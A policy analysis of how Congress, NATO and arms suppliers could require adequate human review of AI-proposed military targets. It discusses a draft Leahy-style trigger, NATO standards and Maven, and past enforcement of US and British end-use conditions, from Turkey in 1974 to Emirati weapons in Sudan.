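Suppose an ally has a targeting cell of 40 officers. Software flags men as suspected members of an armed group, and the officers approve each one in about 20 seconds, as Israeli officers reportedly did with the Lavender system. One strike kills a family because the software linked the father to a phone number that once belonged to someone else.

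The State Department probably could not bar the cell for its hurried approvals alone, because the Leahy laws require a violation and a careless procedure is not one of the acts officials look for. The family's deaths make the case stronger, but the closest category is extrajudicial killing, which suggests that the killers meant to kill someone they had no right to kill. These officers thought they were attacking a fighter, which is generally lawful in war.

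A lawyer could instead rely on the phrase "other flagrant denial of the right to life". If commanders know the software is wrong about one man in ten and still order officers to approve its whole list without checking, they accept that many of the men on it will have been misidentified. Calling that flagrant is reasonable, and the wording doesn't rule it out. But the State Department would have to adopt this reading, and the department has been slow to act against Israeli units even over deaths in custody.

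The evidence might be less of a problem than the definition. Six insiders who describe the same practice could well support a "reasonable belief", even if they are anonymous. But they would have to identify a unit, because officials could not tell which unit to list from an account of how "the army" approves targets.

The Congressional Research Service notes that officials may also bar a unit from aid for other conduct as a matter of policy. An administration that cared about human judgment in targeting could therefore cut off aid to the targeting cell, but the next administration could restore it.

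Congress would need to write a new trigger for a mandatory cut-off. It has already written separate provisions that seek to deny certain aid to units that commit sexual exploitation or abuse, or that use excessive force against peaceful protesters. It is unclear how officials apply these provisions or whether they are part of Leahy vetting.

### A draft trigger for AI targeting

A new provision might read:

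A law modelled on the Leahy laws could bar the United States from assisting a foreign targeting organisation if the Secretary of State has credible information that, over any 30-day period, it regularly approved attacks on targets that software proposed without adequate review. Review would be adequate if a qualified person, free to refuse, examined current evidence other than the software's output before approving the target. Failure to provide a sample of approval records within 60 days of a request would count as credible information. The ban would cover targeting software, data, updates and training, including those the foreign government buys with its own money. It would also take effect if the Secretary had not decided a case within 90 days of opening it. Assistance could resume when the organisation had corrected its procedure, passed a test with planted errors and supplied complete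 records for 90 days.

Clause (a) concerns the procedure, so nobody has to prove that a particular strike was a crime. At the State Department's estimate of 100 hours per incident, investigating 500 strikes would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years for one person. Checking a sample of 150 approval records at 15 minutes each would take less than 40 hours. The sample would show whether officers had looked at the evidence, though not how many civilians died.

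Clause (c) is included because the ally holds the proof. Clause (d) covers purchases, which the Leahy laws leave out, but it withholds less. The ally would lose help with the activity it was doing badly, but could still get ammunition and air defence missiles.

Under clause (e), a case that officials ignore ends in a ban. This would reverse the incentive behind the Israeli backlog, but it could be abused. If every complaint opened a case, Russia could file thousands against Ukrainian units and wait for the deadlines to pass. Letting officials choose which complaints become cases would allow them to protect a favoured ally by never opening one. Congress could limit both problems by having an inspector general open cases, based on evidence that names an organisation and describes its practice.

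### Targeting cells that serve many units

The Leahy laws work best when the unit that commits the abuse also receives the aid. In AI targeting, these may be different units. For example, a cell of 40 officers might choose targets for 12 air squadrons and nine artillery battalions. The squadrons receive American jets and bombs, while the cell needs computers and analysts and may get little from the United States.

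If the State Department barred only the targeting cell, the squadrons would keep dropping American bombs on the targets the cell chose. Barring everyone who used those targets would cut off much of the ally's combat force, including pilots who had no way to check the coordinates. Officials who hesitated to bar one battalion in Israel would be very unlikely to do that.

The draft deals with this by withholding software, data and training, which do go to the cell or the network it uses. The penalty would be weak against an ally that had written its own software and collected its own data. Congress could add guided bombs to clause (d), but only in proportion to the cell's share of the ally's targets, a figure the ally would supply.

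An army can also evade a ban by reorganising. After reports of extrajudicial killings by a police unit in El Salvador, American aid reportedly continued until the government disbanded the unit in 2018. According to Keith and Uppal, several of its officers joined a new unit that later received American support too. A targeting cell would be even easier to rename. The ban should therefore follow the commander, the software and the approval procedure to any successor, and end only when the successor meets clause (f).

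### Errors that are not crimes

Under the Leahy laws, a unit usually regains eligibility for aid when its government brings the offenders to justice. This remedy makes little sense when officers followed orders and nobody committed a crime. A government might prosecute a junior officer to recover its aid while leaving in place the quota that caused the mistake. Clause (f) instead requires a better procedure.

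A careful review can also end in disaster. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser with the new Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) attributes the disaster to human errors combined with misidentification by the system. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

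One error like that would not meet the draft's test of regular approval without adequate review, so a unit that killed 290 civilians could keep its aid. Many people would find that wrong. But ending aid after a single mistake would give armies a strong reason to hide mistakes, and an army with no real review could keep its aid as long as it happened to avoid one. Compensation and a public investigation are better responses to a single error, and a supplier could require them in a separate term.

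Air defence would need its own rule. A crew with an incoming missile 40 seconds away does not have time to check a second source, so clause (b) as drafted would penalise it for firing.

### Who would enforce the trigger

The State Department would apply the new trigger with fewer people to advise it. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon had cut its staff working to reduce civilian harm from 40 to nine, according to Thompson and colleagues. Vetters used to torture allegations would also need training to read targeting logs.

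Congress could enforce some of the conditions itself. Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, which bans security aid to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, lets a senator force a vote on a country's record. Senator Bernie Sanders used it for the first time in January 2024, almost 50 years after its enactment, to seek a report on Israel. If the Senate had agreed, it could then have voted on restricting aid. A similar procedure for targeting organisations would at least make senators take a public position, though many would probably vote according to their view of the ally, regardless of the approval records.

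## Alliance standards for interoperable AI

Governments are reluctant to cut off an ally's aid over how its officers approve targets. An alliance can instead agree on standards that a force must meet before it joins shared operations, which is less confrontational. NATO has done this for decades with ammunition, radios and fuel connections. Human judgment is much harder to standardise, because an army that reviews targets carelessly can still connect to its allies' network, whereas if it ignores the ammunition standard, their shells won't fit its guns.

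### NATO's six principles

In their 2021 AI strategy, NATO's members committed to six Principles of Responsible Use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Three bear most directly on target approval. In the accountability principle, the alliance calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". For NATO, traceability means that people can understand an application and review its sources and procedures. Governability includes appropriate interaction between people and machines and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

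An army that approved each target in 20 seconds could claim to meet all three principles, because it could name the officer responsible for every strike, produce some record of what the software proposed and show that someone could turn the software off. The principles are a baseline under the strategy, so members can be stricter, but the strategy does not define how much review is enough.

In its 2024 revision of the strategy, NATO promised more practical tools, including standards, assessment templates and a network of test centres. It also wanted "measurable steps" to integrate AI into members' forces through the process by which it sets each country's capability targets. A year later, NATO leaders endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within 24 months. A defence minister may therefore have to explain to allies why adoption is late, but faces no comparable deadline for showing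 that officers review targets properly.

### The missing certification standard

NATO assigned its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which has one nominee from each member, to put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 to start work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) said the standard was due by the end of that year. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, updated on November 30, 2026, records the start of this work but not its completion, though the board may have finished a version without announcing it.

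Even a finished standard would bind only NATO's own commands and agencies. NATO's founding document for the board lets members use the board's tools "on a voluntary basis". The people in charge of NATO's AI projects assess themselves against the six principles, and the board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

The document also describes the planned certification as a process standard, which generally covers how an organisation works rather than the results it gets. It might require a headquarters to write down a procedure for reviewing targets, train staff in it and check that they follow it. A headquarters could do all this and still miss half the software's mistakes. The standard would be more useful if it also required a test with planted errors and a record of the score. A supplier could then cite the standard in a sales contract instead of negotiating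 its own version with every ally.

### How NATO standards bind members

NATO's usual instrument is the standardization agreement, or STANAG, in which members agree to implement a standard "in whole or in part, with or without reservation" (NATO's *Standardization*). Members that do not meet the prerequisites can ratify an agreement without implementing it (*standardimisleping* in the Estonian military dictionary Militerm). The standardization recommendation is a weaker instrument that requires no commitment (Czech Ministry of Defence's *Standardization in NATO*).

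NATO's targeting doctrine shows how far members can depart from alliance standards. Members agreed to use the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) through a standardization agreement (STANAG), but the United States entered ten reservations. In one, it reserved the right to follow American doctrine in NATO targeting operations because American doctrine defines a target more narrowly. In another, it recommended that NATO model its target lists on the American process.

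A third reservation matters more for AI. Under NATO's text, officers who doubt whether a normally civilian object is contributing to military action should presume that it is not. The United States replied that customary law contains no such presumption. If software flagged a school as a possible command post on weak evidence, officers from two countries could start from different assumptions. The Pentagon moved closer to NATO's position when it revised its law of war manual in 2023, so the reservation may be out of date.

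STANAGs have some force because NATO uses its standards to evaluate units and certify them for its multinational standby forces. A battalion that fails may lose its place. A standard on target review could work the same way, requiring a headquarters to pass the planted-error test before it could run strikes for the alliance.

### Losing access to the network

NATO can also keep a force off its shared networks. Under an arrangement called Federated Mission Networking, countries connect their own systems into one network for a particular operation or exercise. Each country keeps control of its forces but accepts requirements agreed in advance. NATO says countries may join a mission network once they reach the required level of compliance.

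The consequences of falling short depend on how much a country can supply. Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* describes a top level for countries that can supply their own infrastructure and essential services, a middle level for those that can supply only some, and a "hosted user" level for those that depend on someone else's. A force that lacks the right equipment may therefore join as a hosted user rather than be left out. This could even help keep human judgment in targeting, because the host would hold the logs.

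Separately, a system may not run on NATO-controlled infrastructure until an authority has certified that it protects classified information, according to *Cybersecurity Standards According to NATO Requirements* (2026), a report from Mykolas Romeris University in Lithuania. The report adds that the main rules are classified or restricted.

These gates keep out systems that leak secrets or cannot exchange data. Published descriptions of them do not cover how carefully a country's officers review targets. But they show that allies will accept a check before connection, and the same procedure could also require a log, in a common format, of who approved each target and on what evidence. The alliance would find this hard to enforce in a war, since if it disconnected a member, everyone else would lose that member's radars and drones. It would do better to apply the requirement in peacetime, when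 a force can fail the check, fix its logs and try again.

### NATO buys Maven

While the review board worked on its standard, NATO's communications agency (NCIA) bought a targeting system, a version of the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, for Allied Command Operations. The agency completed the purchase on March 25, 2025, six months after stating the requirement, making it one of the fastest procurements in NATO's history. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (NCIA, 2025) lists intelligence fusion, targeting and faster decisions among the system's uses.

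Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on June 22, 2026 and is fully accredited to run on NATO's classified network, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, published in November, refers only to initial operating capability, but reports that all 32 members have access and that NATO expects to extend the system beyond Allied Command Operations. NATO's two announcements do not mention an assessment against the six principles. NATO may well have done one, since its 2021 strategy promised risk or impact assessments before deploying AI.

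A shared product can become a standard without any agreement. American commands already used Maven heavily when NATO chose it (Breaking Defense, 2025, *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension*). In November 2026 Poland bought it for its own forces (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*) under a five-year, $300 million contract (Warsaw Business Journal, 2026, *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir*). If Maven's approval screen had a required field for independent evidence, officers in many armies would have to fill it in, and their governments would not have to ratify anything. A single button that approved a whole list would spread the habit of bulk approval just as easily.

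Not every ally wants to depend on Maven. Seyfferth (2026) reports in *Palantir versichert Europa* that Germany's armed forces are doing without it, even though Palantir says that neither it nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. If Palantir is right, NATO would have to enforce any conditions on Maven's use itself, by controlling who has an account and what each account allows.

### One target in a shared system

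Suppose software scanning satellite images flags a warehouse in an enemy port as a drone depot. Under NATO doctrine, the warehouse goes through several stages before anyone attacks it, and a required approval, a log entry or a national restriction can be added at each stage.

| Stage in NATO's doctrine | What the system could require |
|---|---|
| NATO's governing council approves types of target, and an annex to the operation plan names who may approve strikes and what to archive | A caseload limit and a list of log entries, written into the annex |
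| Analysts record the warehouse's identity, location and function | A log entry with the software version, and one source the software did not use |
| Intelligence staff at a higher command check the accuracy of the intelligence | False nominations mixed in with the real ones |
| A board with operations, intelligence and legal staff decides whether the warehouse is a valid target | Two named approvals, with reasons for any refusal |
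| The commander approves a prioritised list | A fresh check of any intelligence older than an agreed limit |
| Staff assign the warehouse to one country's aircraft | A national restriction that holds the assignment until that country's officer approves |
| Staff assess the damage and track civilian casualties | A log entry that links any harm to the evidence behind the approval |

This is already much stricter than the process the Israeli sources described, because several people with different jobs look at the warehouse. But each may assume that someone else has checked the facts. If the software fills in the analysts' record, and the higher command and the board both read only that record, the three reviews provide no more scrutiny than a single review would.

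The doctrine also has a faster route for targets that appear during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. Staff have to develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target in whatever time they have. Commanders can delegate the authority to approve an attack, and the doctrine allows for the added risk that urgent targets may involve. AI is likely to send many more targets down this route by finding them sooner. The annex would therefore need the same limits on urgent approvals as a supplier's contract.

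The need to strike targets faster is the strongest reason to expect pressure on these checks. *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from the NATO-linked air power centre JAPCC, reports that NATO struggled to strike 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011. The centre expects a war with an equal opponent to require hundreds a day. It blames NATO's difficulty on the shortage of trained targeting staff, slow data systems and the "legal and policy friction" of an alliance.

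An alliance can at least share the work of reviewing targets. At the review rate used earlier for the Iran campaign, 300 targets a day would take about 53 officers, fewer than two from each member. Training them would take time. A small ally that could never staff such a team alone could contribute one officer.

### When allies' rules differ

Under NATO doctrine, national guidance on targeting is a sovereign right. A country can attach caveats to the use of its forces and veto their part in a particular strike. According to Utrecht University, many coalitions give this job to a "red card holder", an official with legal and intelligence advisers who makes sure the country's forces stay within their national mandate. NATO's 2021 doctrine no longer uses the term, but countries still have the veto.

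Suppose Dutch rules required two officers to check independent evidence for the warehouse and American rules did not. If the evidence were missing, the Dutch representative would refuse the strike, but the commander could assign it to American aircraft instead. The veto would keep Dutch pilots out of a badly reviewed strike without protecting anyone inside the warehouse.

A country has more influence over a strike that depends on something only it can provide. If Dutch drone video were the only recent evidence about a warehouse, for example, the Netherlands could share it on condition that two officers review any target based on it. The system could attach that condition to the video as a label and block the target from moving forward until both officers' names were entered. A country would then have a veto over the use of its data as well as its aircraft.

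However, several governments want fewer caveats. In October 2025 the US ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, complained that national caveats on fighter jets made it harder for the alliance's top commander to respond immediately. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, supported harmonising the regulations into "one set of rules" (Euronews, 2025). They were discussing fighter jets rather than AI, but allies writing one set of rules for target review would face the same choice. They could adopt the strictest member's rule or drop it, and a commander who wants speed will prefer to drop it.

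### The cluster munitions precedent

Allies have had different legal duties before. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, bans weapons that scatter bomblets, many of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. Its parties may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons, or help anyone else to do so. Most NATO members joined, but the United States did not.

Article 21 of the convention deals with the resulting problem by letting a party take part in military operations with a state outside the treaty, even if that state might do things the treaty forbids the party to do. The party still may not use cluster munitions itself or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control". It must also tell its partners about its obligations and do its best to discourage them from using the weapons.

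States disagree about how much help this permits. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan have supported the view that Article 21 can override the ban on assistance during joint operations. Canada's 2014 law lets a Canadian officer serving with an ally direct an operation in which that ally may use cluster munitions. More than 30 other states have said that deliberate assistance remains illegal even in a joint operation.

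The convention did change some allied practice. The United States removed its cluster munitions from bases in Norway and Britain in 2010. But it began sending them to Ukraine in 2023, and some reportedly passed through Germany, which is a party to the treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia.

A similar clause for AI targeting would let careful and less careful allies keep fighting together, which is probably the only arrangement NATO would accept. It would not solve the warehouse problem, because the Dutch could not ask for a strike without proper review but could still hand over the file and let the Americans decide. Violations would also be harder to detect. Investigators can identify a cluster bomb from its fragments, but the only evidence of a rushed approval would be in a log. An AI clause would therefore have to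 require each ally to keep a record of its reviews and let the others see it after a joint strike, a rule the cluster munitions treaty could do without.

The duty to discourage is also worth copying. It gives an official from a small country a legal reason to raise the subject with a powerful ally, and the official can present raising it as a routine obligation rather than an accusation.

### Voluntary declarations

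A political declaration can reach more countries than NATO can, because any government may endorse it. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Endorsing states agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and that defence personnel should be able to audit the methods behind military AI. They also agreed to train users well enough to make informed judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias.

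The training commitment directly addresses the problem of officers who approve whatever the software proposes. But the declaration has no inspections and no penalty for ministries that do nothing, so its effect depends on what each defence ministry does with it. An official who already wants better training, for example, can cite the declaration in a budget request.

A separate series of summits has addressed responsible military AI. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in 2023. Israel attended but did not sign. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding list of 20 principles that affirmed human responsibility for AI weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The new text was more concrete than the first,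 which may have deterred some governments. Tension between Washington and its European allies may also have contributed.

### Who sets the level

Supporters argue that shared standards spread good practice without threats. An officer learns a procedure in a NATO course, uses it in exercises and takes it home, and nobody has to accuse an ally of anything. This seems right for skills and formats. Members want their systems to work together, so if the alliance adopted a common log, most would probably use it even though nobody could force them to.

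Critics reply that allies settle on the standards the leading supplier prefers. NATO's AI principles support this claim. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, which said AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Their text included the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care". NATO's list a year later kept that phrase, renamed equitability as bias mitigation and added lawfulness. The alliance then bought the targeting system that American commands were using. The United States did not necessarily impose any of this, since European governments also wanted flexible wording and a system that was ready to use.

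The critics' case is strongest for rules that would slow operations. A common log helps allies exchange data, so the United States has little reason to oppose it. A limit of 16 targets per officer would slow American operations, and NATO's rules would let Washington enter a reservation or refuse to agree. The alliance is therefore a good place to agree on what to record, but not on how much review is enough.

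Smaller allies could still raise the level of human review by coordinating their caveats. If one country refuses a badly reviewed target, a commander can easily find other aircraft. But if ten European air forces all required two approvals and independent evidence, the commander would often save time by reviewing every target that way from the start. The ten would not need American consent, because each can already set its own rules. But they would have to keep to those rules during a war, when American officers would be pressing them to move faster.

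### Buyers outside NATO

Israel, Ukraine and the Gulf states are major recipients of Western arms but are not NATO members. Some non-members can join mission networks, and the Wikipedia article *Federated Mission Networking* lists seven such countries as participants. Under NATO doctrine, a partner may have to name a representative who can approve targets quickly before it joins the targeting process. NATO could also require a log of approvals.

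A common logging standard would give NATO the most influence over a partner that needs its data. Ukraine uses allied intelligence in Delta and is developing new technology with the alliance, so it has good reasons to adopt a common log. Israel has built its own targeting systems and would lose much less by staying out. For Israel and the Gulf states, a supplier would have to make the standard a condition of the transfer. That condition would still be easier to defend than one written for a single buyer, because the supplier could say that its own allies had accepted the same terms, provided that its own forces followed them too.

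## What suppliers did when conditions were broken

All foreign buyers of American weapons, including Israel and the Gulf states, already accept conditions on them. Outsiders and American officials have accused several buyers of breaking those conditions. How the United States responded gives some idea of how it would treat an ally that broke a promise about AI targeting.

### The permitted-use rule

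Under the Arms Export Control Act, a government that buys American weapons must agree to use them only for the purposes for which the United States supplied them. The act's list of purposes includes internal security, "legitimate self-defense" and collective action consistent with the UN Charter. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* notes that the act defines neither internal security nor self-defence, so the president or Congress has to decide what the terms cover when a dispute arises.

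A buyer loses its eligibility in stages:

1. The president learns that a substantial violation may have occurred and promptly tells Congress. The president does not have to reach a conclusion at this point.
2. The president determines in writing that the violation did occur. Congress can make the same determination by joint resolution, which the president can veto.
3. The buyer can get no more American credit, make no new purchases and receive nothing it has already ordered. The president can let cash sales and deliveries continue by certifying that a halt would seriously harm US security, unless Congress has passed its own resolution.
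4. The buyer regains its eligibility once the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not happen again.

A violation can be substantial because of the quantity of weapons or the gravity of the consequences, so a single strike could qualify. But between 1976, when Congress gave the law its present form, and March 2012, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the record, neither the president nor Congress completed the second stage.

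Presidents who wanted to act used milder powers instead. They can suspend a government sale in "unusual or compelling circumstances" and revoke a commercial licence whenever they think it advisable. Neither step requires a finding that the buyer did anything wrong. These powers cover only future deliveries. The United States has no legal authority to compel a buyer to return weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Modifying or Ending Sales of U.S.-Origin Defense Articles* (2020).

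The permitted-use rule is a poor fit for AI targeting because it penalises only use for an unauthorised purpose. An army that approves each target in 20 seconds may still be defending its country, which is an authorised purpose. However, the rule also covers agreements that set narrower purposes than the act does. A sales agreement could allow an ally to use guided bombs only against targets that two qualified officers have reviewed. The ally's lawyers might reply that two-officer review is a procedure rather than a purpose, so Congress should settle the point in the statute.

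The law has another gap for weapons that a buyer passes on. The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* bars credit to a country that transfers American weapons without consent, but the separate bar on cash sales mentions only unauthorised use. A government that can pay cash could give American targeting equipment to a militia and, under this provision, remain eligible to buy more. The president could still suspend its deliveries under the milder powers.

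### Six cases

The table covers the best-known disputes about American conditions, along with a recent one that involves European suppliers.

| Case | Condition | Who brought the problem to light | Response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey in Cyprus, 1974 | A 1947 agreement on the use of American equipment | Nobody had to, because the invasion was public | Congress imposed an embargo, eased it in October 1975 and let it end in September 1978 | Turkish troops were still on the island when the embargo ended |
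| Israel in Lebanon, 1982 | A 1952 agreement limiting use to security and self-defence | Public allegations, which a House committee then examined | No new cluster bomb exports for six years | Israel made its own cluster weapons |
| Israel in Lebanon, 2006 | Secret limits on using cluster munitions near civilians | UN mine-clearance staff | A preliminary finding of likely violations, with no penalty announced | Israel switched to Israeli-made cluster munitions |
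| Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in Yemen, from 2015 | The permitted-use rule and a later test on civilian harm | UN investigators | Partial suspensions | The air campaign continued for years |
| Israel in Rafah, 2024 | A presidential warning about attacks on populated areas | Nobody had to, because Israel had announced its plans | The United States held back heavy bombs for over eight months | Israel went ahead and later ordered heavy bombs from its own industry |
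| The Emirates and Sudan, from 2024 | Promises not to pass weapons on | A Sudanese armed group, then journalists | A UN inquiry and a British licence review that led to no suspensions | Britain went on selling military aircraft to the Emirates |

### The embargo on Turkey

Turkey is the only case in the table in which Congress cut off an ally against the president's wishes. The White House stopped new credits and major cash sales in late July 1974, but it kept selling spare parts for equipment Turkey already had, and it lifted the suspension in October. Congress then voted for a full embargo but gave President Ford two chances to delay it, and he used both.

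As a result, the full embargo was in force for only 20 days in December 1974 and eight months from February 1975. A partial embargo lasted three more years. Turkey could therefore see from the start that half of the American government was working to restore supplies. An ally accused of careless target review would probably have similar support in Washington.

### Cluster munitions in Lebanon

The cluster munitions dispute is the closest precedent for a condition on target review, because it concerned the choice of targets. In July 1982, after reports that Israel had used American cluster bombs against civilian areas around Beirut, the Reagan administration concluded that Israel "may" have violated the 1952 agreement. Four days later it stopped exporting cluster bombs to Israel. Exports resumed in 1988 under special rules. The rules are secret, but Arms Control Today's *Israeli Cluster Munitions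 Use Examined* says they are generally understood to bar use in populated areas or against targets that are not strictly military.

In 2006 Israel used cluster munitions in Lebanon again, in its war with the armed group Hezbollah. Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* cites a UN estimate that Israel fired as many as four million bomblets in 962 strikes. About 90% of the strikes came in the last 72 hours of the war, when a ceasefire was already in sight. By January 2008, unexploded bomblets had killed or injured at least 192 civilians and 29 people clearing them.

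UN field staff supplied the first evidence. They had found hundreds of American-type bomblets by the time Washington opened its inquiry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Investigates Israel’s Use of Cluster Bombs*. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2009) quotes a count from late August 2006 of 1,540 American-made bomblets and 631 Israeli ones. About 71% of the bomblets in this early count were American, although Israel had been making its own cluster weapons since the 1982 ban.

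In January 2007 the State Department told Congress of "likely violations", but stressed that the finding was preliminary. Fifteen months later, Senator Leahy asked Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice whether Israel had broken the agreement. Rice answered, "It's a 'may have,' but I don't know where it is."

Secrecy made the condition harder to enforce. UN staff counting bomblets in a village could not compare their findings with terms they had never seen. The State Department's spokesman said that such agreements often touch on the buyer's rules of engagement, which are secret too. Terms on AI target review would raise the same problem. A supplier and an ally could at least publish a summary stating, for example, that two officers must approve each target. Journalists and the ally's own soldiers could then recognise a breach.

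It is also unclear how well Israel's own limits reached the soldiers who fired. An internal army inquiry found that units had fired into populated areas against regulations and had not always followed the chief of staff's orders. Some commanders insisted they had acted within their orders. A later army inquiry found that using the weapons was legal and that most had landed in open, uninhabited areas. A government commission criticised "the lack of clarity of the commands". If an ally's defence ministry signs a caseload limit, the agreement should also require the ministry to write the limit into the orders of every targeting cell.

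JTA, a Jewish news agency, predicted in 2007 that the United States would not repeat the 1982 ban. It noted that Israel had started the earlier war, but in 2006 was fighting a militia that hid among civilians. A senior Democratic congressional aide told the agency that Congress would not get worked up over Israel when the administration was doing little about violations by Pakistan. The aide also accused the administration of hypocrisy for criticising Israel's assassinations and then carrying out its own. A supplier whose officers hurry through their own target lists would face the same charge of hypocrisy if it tried to punish an ally for doing so.

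Congress responded in December 2007 with a law restricting future exports of cluster munitions. At least 99% of the bomblets had to work in tests, and the buyer had to agree to use them only against "clearly defined military targets" and not where civilians were known to be present. The following year Israel announced that it would buy the Israeli-made M85 instead of American cluster munitions.

The M85's supporters said that only 1% of its bomblets failed to explode, but a Norwegian study put the figure closer to 10%. Targeting software could easily have a similar gap between its claimed and actual error rates, so an error-rate limit should apply to results in the field as well.

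### Yemen

End-use monitoring led officials to check on armoured vehicles that the Emirates had reportedly passed to partners in Yemen, but it produced no reports of misuse in the air campaign. Even so, according to DAWN's *'Conditionality'*, the Obama administration briefly withheld some guided missiles from Saudi Arabia, then released them while the abuses continued. In 2021 the Biden administration paused certain sales to Saudi Arabia, reportedly including bombs and missiles for use against ground targets.

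In between, the law allowed the first Trump administration to keep refuelling Saudi and Emirati warplanes in the air only if it certified that both governments were taking demonstrable steps to reduce the risk to civilians. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified this in 2018. DAWN, which campaigns against American support for abusive governments in the region, says he did so "despite overwhelming evidence to the contrary". A mandatory cut-off can give officials a reason to describe an ally's conduct as better than it is. This danger would be greater for AI targeting, because the public cannot see whether reviews are adequate in the way it can see that a hospital or wedding has been bombed.

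### The hold on heavy bombs in 2024

The Rafah case differs from the others because the United States acted on what an ally was about to do. In spring 2024 Israel was preparing a ground offensive in Rafah, a city in southern Gaza where about 1.4 million people had gathered. American officials had spent weeks asking for a plan to protect them. In May the Biden administration paused a shipment of 2,000-pound and 500-pound bombs. On May 8 President Biden said that Israel would not get American support if its forces went into "these population centers", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Review of an Arms Sale to Israel* (2024).

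Israel went into Rafah. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later argued that the operation had been restrained compared with the original plan, so the pressure may have had some effect. Or the administration may have lowered its standard once the operation was under way. Outsiders could not tell, because Biden had not specified how large an attack, or on which districts, would violate his condition.

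The administration later released the 500-pound bombs but withheld the heavier ones until it left office. In late January 2025, President Trump released 1,800 of the heavier bombs, which together weighed about 1,600 tonnes. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Foreign Aid to Israel* (2025) reports that Israel received more than 90,000 tons of American weapons and equipment between October 2023 and May 2025, so the withheld bombs equaled about 2% of that total. In August 2024, while the hold was still in place, the administration had notified Congress of possible sales worth over $20 billion, including up to 50 new fighter jets.

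Even this limited step met resistance in the House, which voted 224 to 187 for a bill that would have barred the use of certain funds to withhold weapons from Israel. In October 2024 the administration made a more specific demand, giving Israel 30 days to take concrete measures on aid to Gaza and warning of consequences under American law. When the 30 days ended, the State Department said it had not concluded that Israel was violating the law.

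The United States released the withheld bombs to Israel because its own government changed, not because of anything Israel did in Rafah or afterwards. Another ally in the same position could reasonably decide to wait for the next US election.

### Emirati weapons in Sudan

In November 2024, fighters allied with Sudan's army stopped a convoy in the desert of North Darfur carrying supplies for the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group they were fighting. They filmed the cargo, including mortar shells made in Bulgaria. The broadcaster France 24 later revealed that the shells had originally been bought for the Emirati military. Human Rights Watch's *From Bogotá to El Fasher* says this is one of three known cases in which equipment from Emirati military stocks appears to have reached the RSF in violation of end-user agreements.

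The Emirates deny supplying the RSF. In 2025 Emirati officials told Reuters that a UN panel's annual report "makes clear" that there was no substantiated evidence against them. But the report mentioned the Emirates only once, in connection with a peacekeeping role, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025), so it is weak support for a claim of innocence. The Emirates rejected another UN report on the subject in September 2026, according to Ata's *UAE calls for immediate ceasefire and civilian-led process in Sudan*.

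The New Arab's *UAE supplied Sudan's notorious RSF militia with UK-made weapons* mentions a photograph of an engine marked "Made in Great Britain" in an armoured vehicle that the RSF allegedly held. It also reports that Britain issued the Emirates a new licence in September 2024 for products of a type that had reportedly gone to Sudan, three months after the first evidence of this appeared. According to Middle East Eye, Mike Lewis, a former member of the UN panel on Sudan, told The Guardian that UN investigators had already documented a decade of Emirati arms diversion.

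The British government says it has reviewed more than 3,000 current and past licences for countries suspected of diverting weapons to Sudan, including 2,000 for the Emirates. A minister said in a written answer in November 2026 that the review had found no evidence of "UK weapons or ammunition" in Sudan and no case for suspending a licence (UK Parliament, *United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The answer does not necessarily contradict the photograph, because an engine is neither a weapon nor ammunition.

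British sales of military aircraft and drones to the Emirates have risen by more than 1,000% since the war in Sudan began, according to a Middle East Eye analysis described in Novara Media's *UK Military Aircraft Sales to UAE Increase 1,000% Amid Sudan Genocide* (2026). One large order can produce a jump of that size, and the Emirates are accused of passing on equipment other than aircraft. Still, the accusations have not made Britain cautious about selling to the Emirates. Human Rights Watch says that American, British and EU statements on the war have mostly condemned "external backers" without naming them.

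### Who found the breaches

No end-use inspector uncovered the problem in any of the six cases. In two, the problem was plain to everyone. In the other four, the evidence came from UN staff, journalists, public allegations and, in Sudan, an enemy of the force that received the weapons.

Famous cases give a skewed picture of how breaches come to light, because a breach usually becomes famous when outsiders publicise it. Inspectors also find other kinds of problems, and the press and recipients had revealed only a small share of the possible violations on the Pentagon agency's list. Officials seem reasonably good at noticing a broken seal or a vehicle in the wrong place, but it is outsiders who have noticed what buyers did with weapons in battle.

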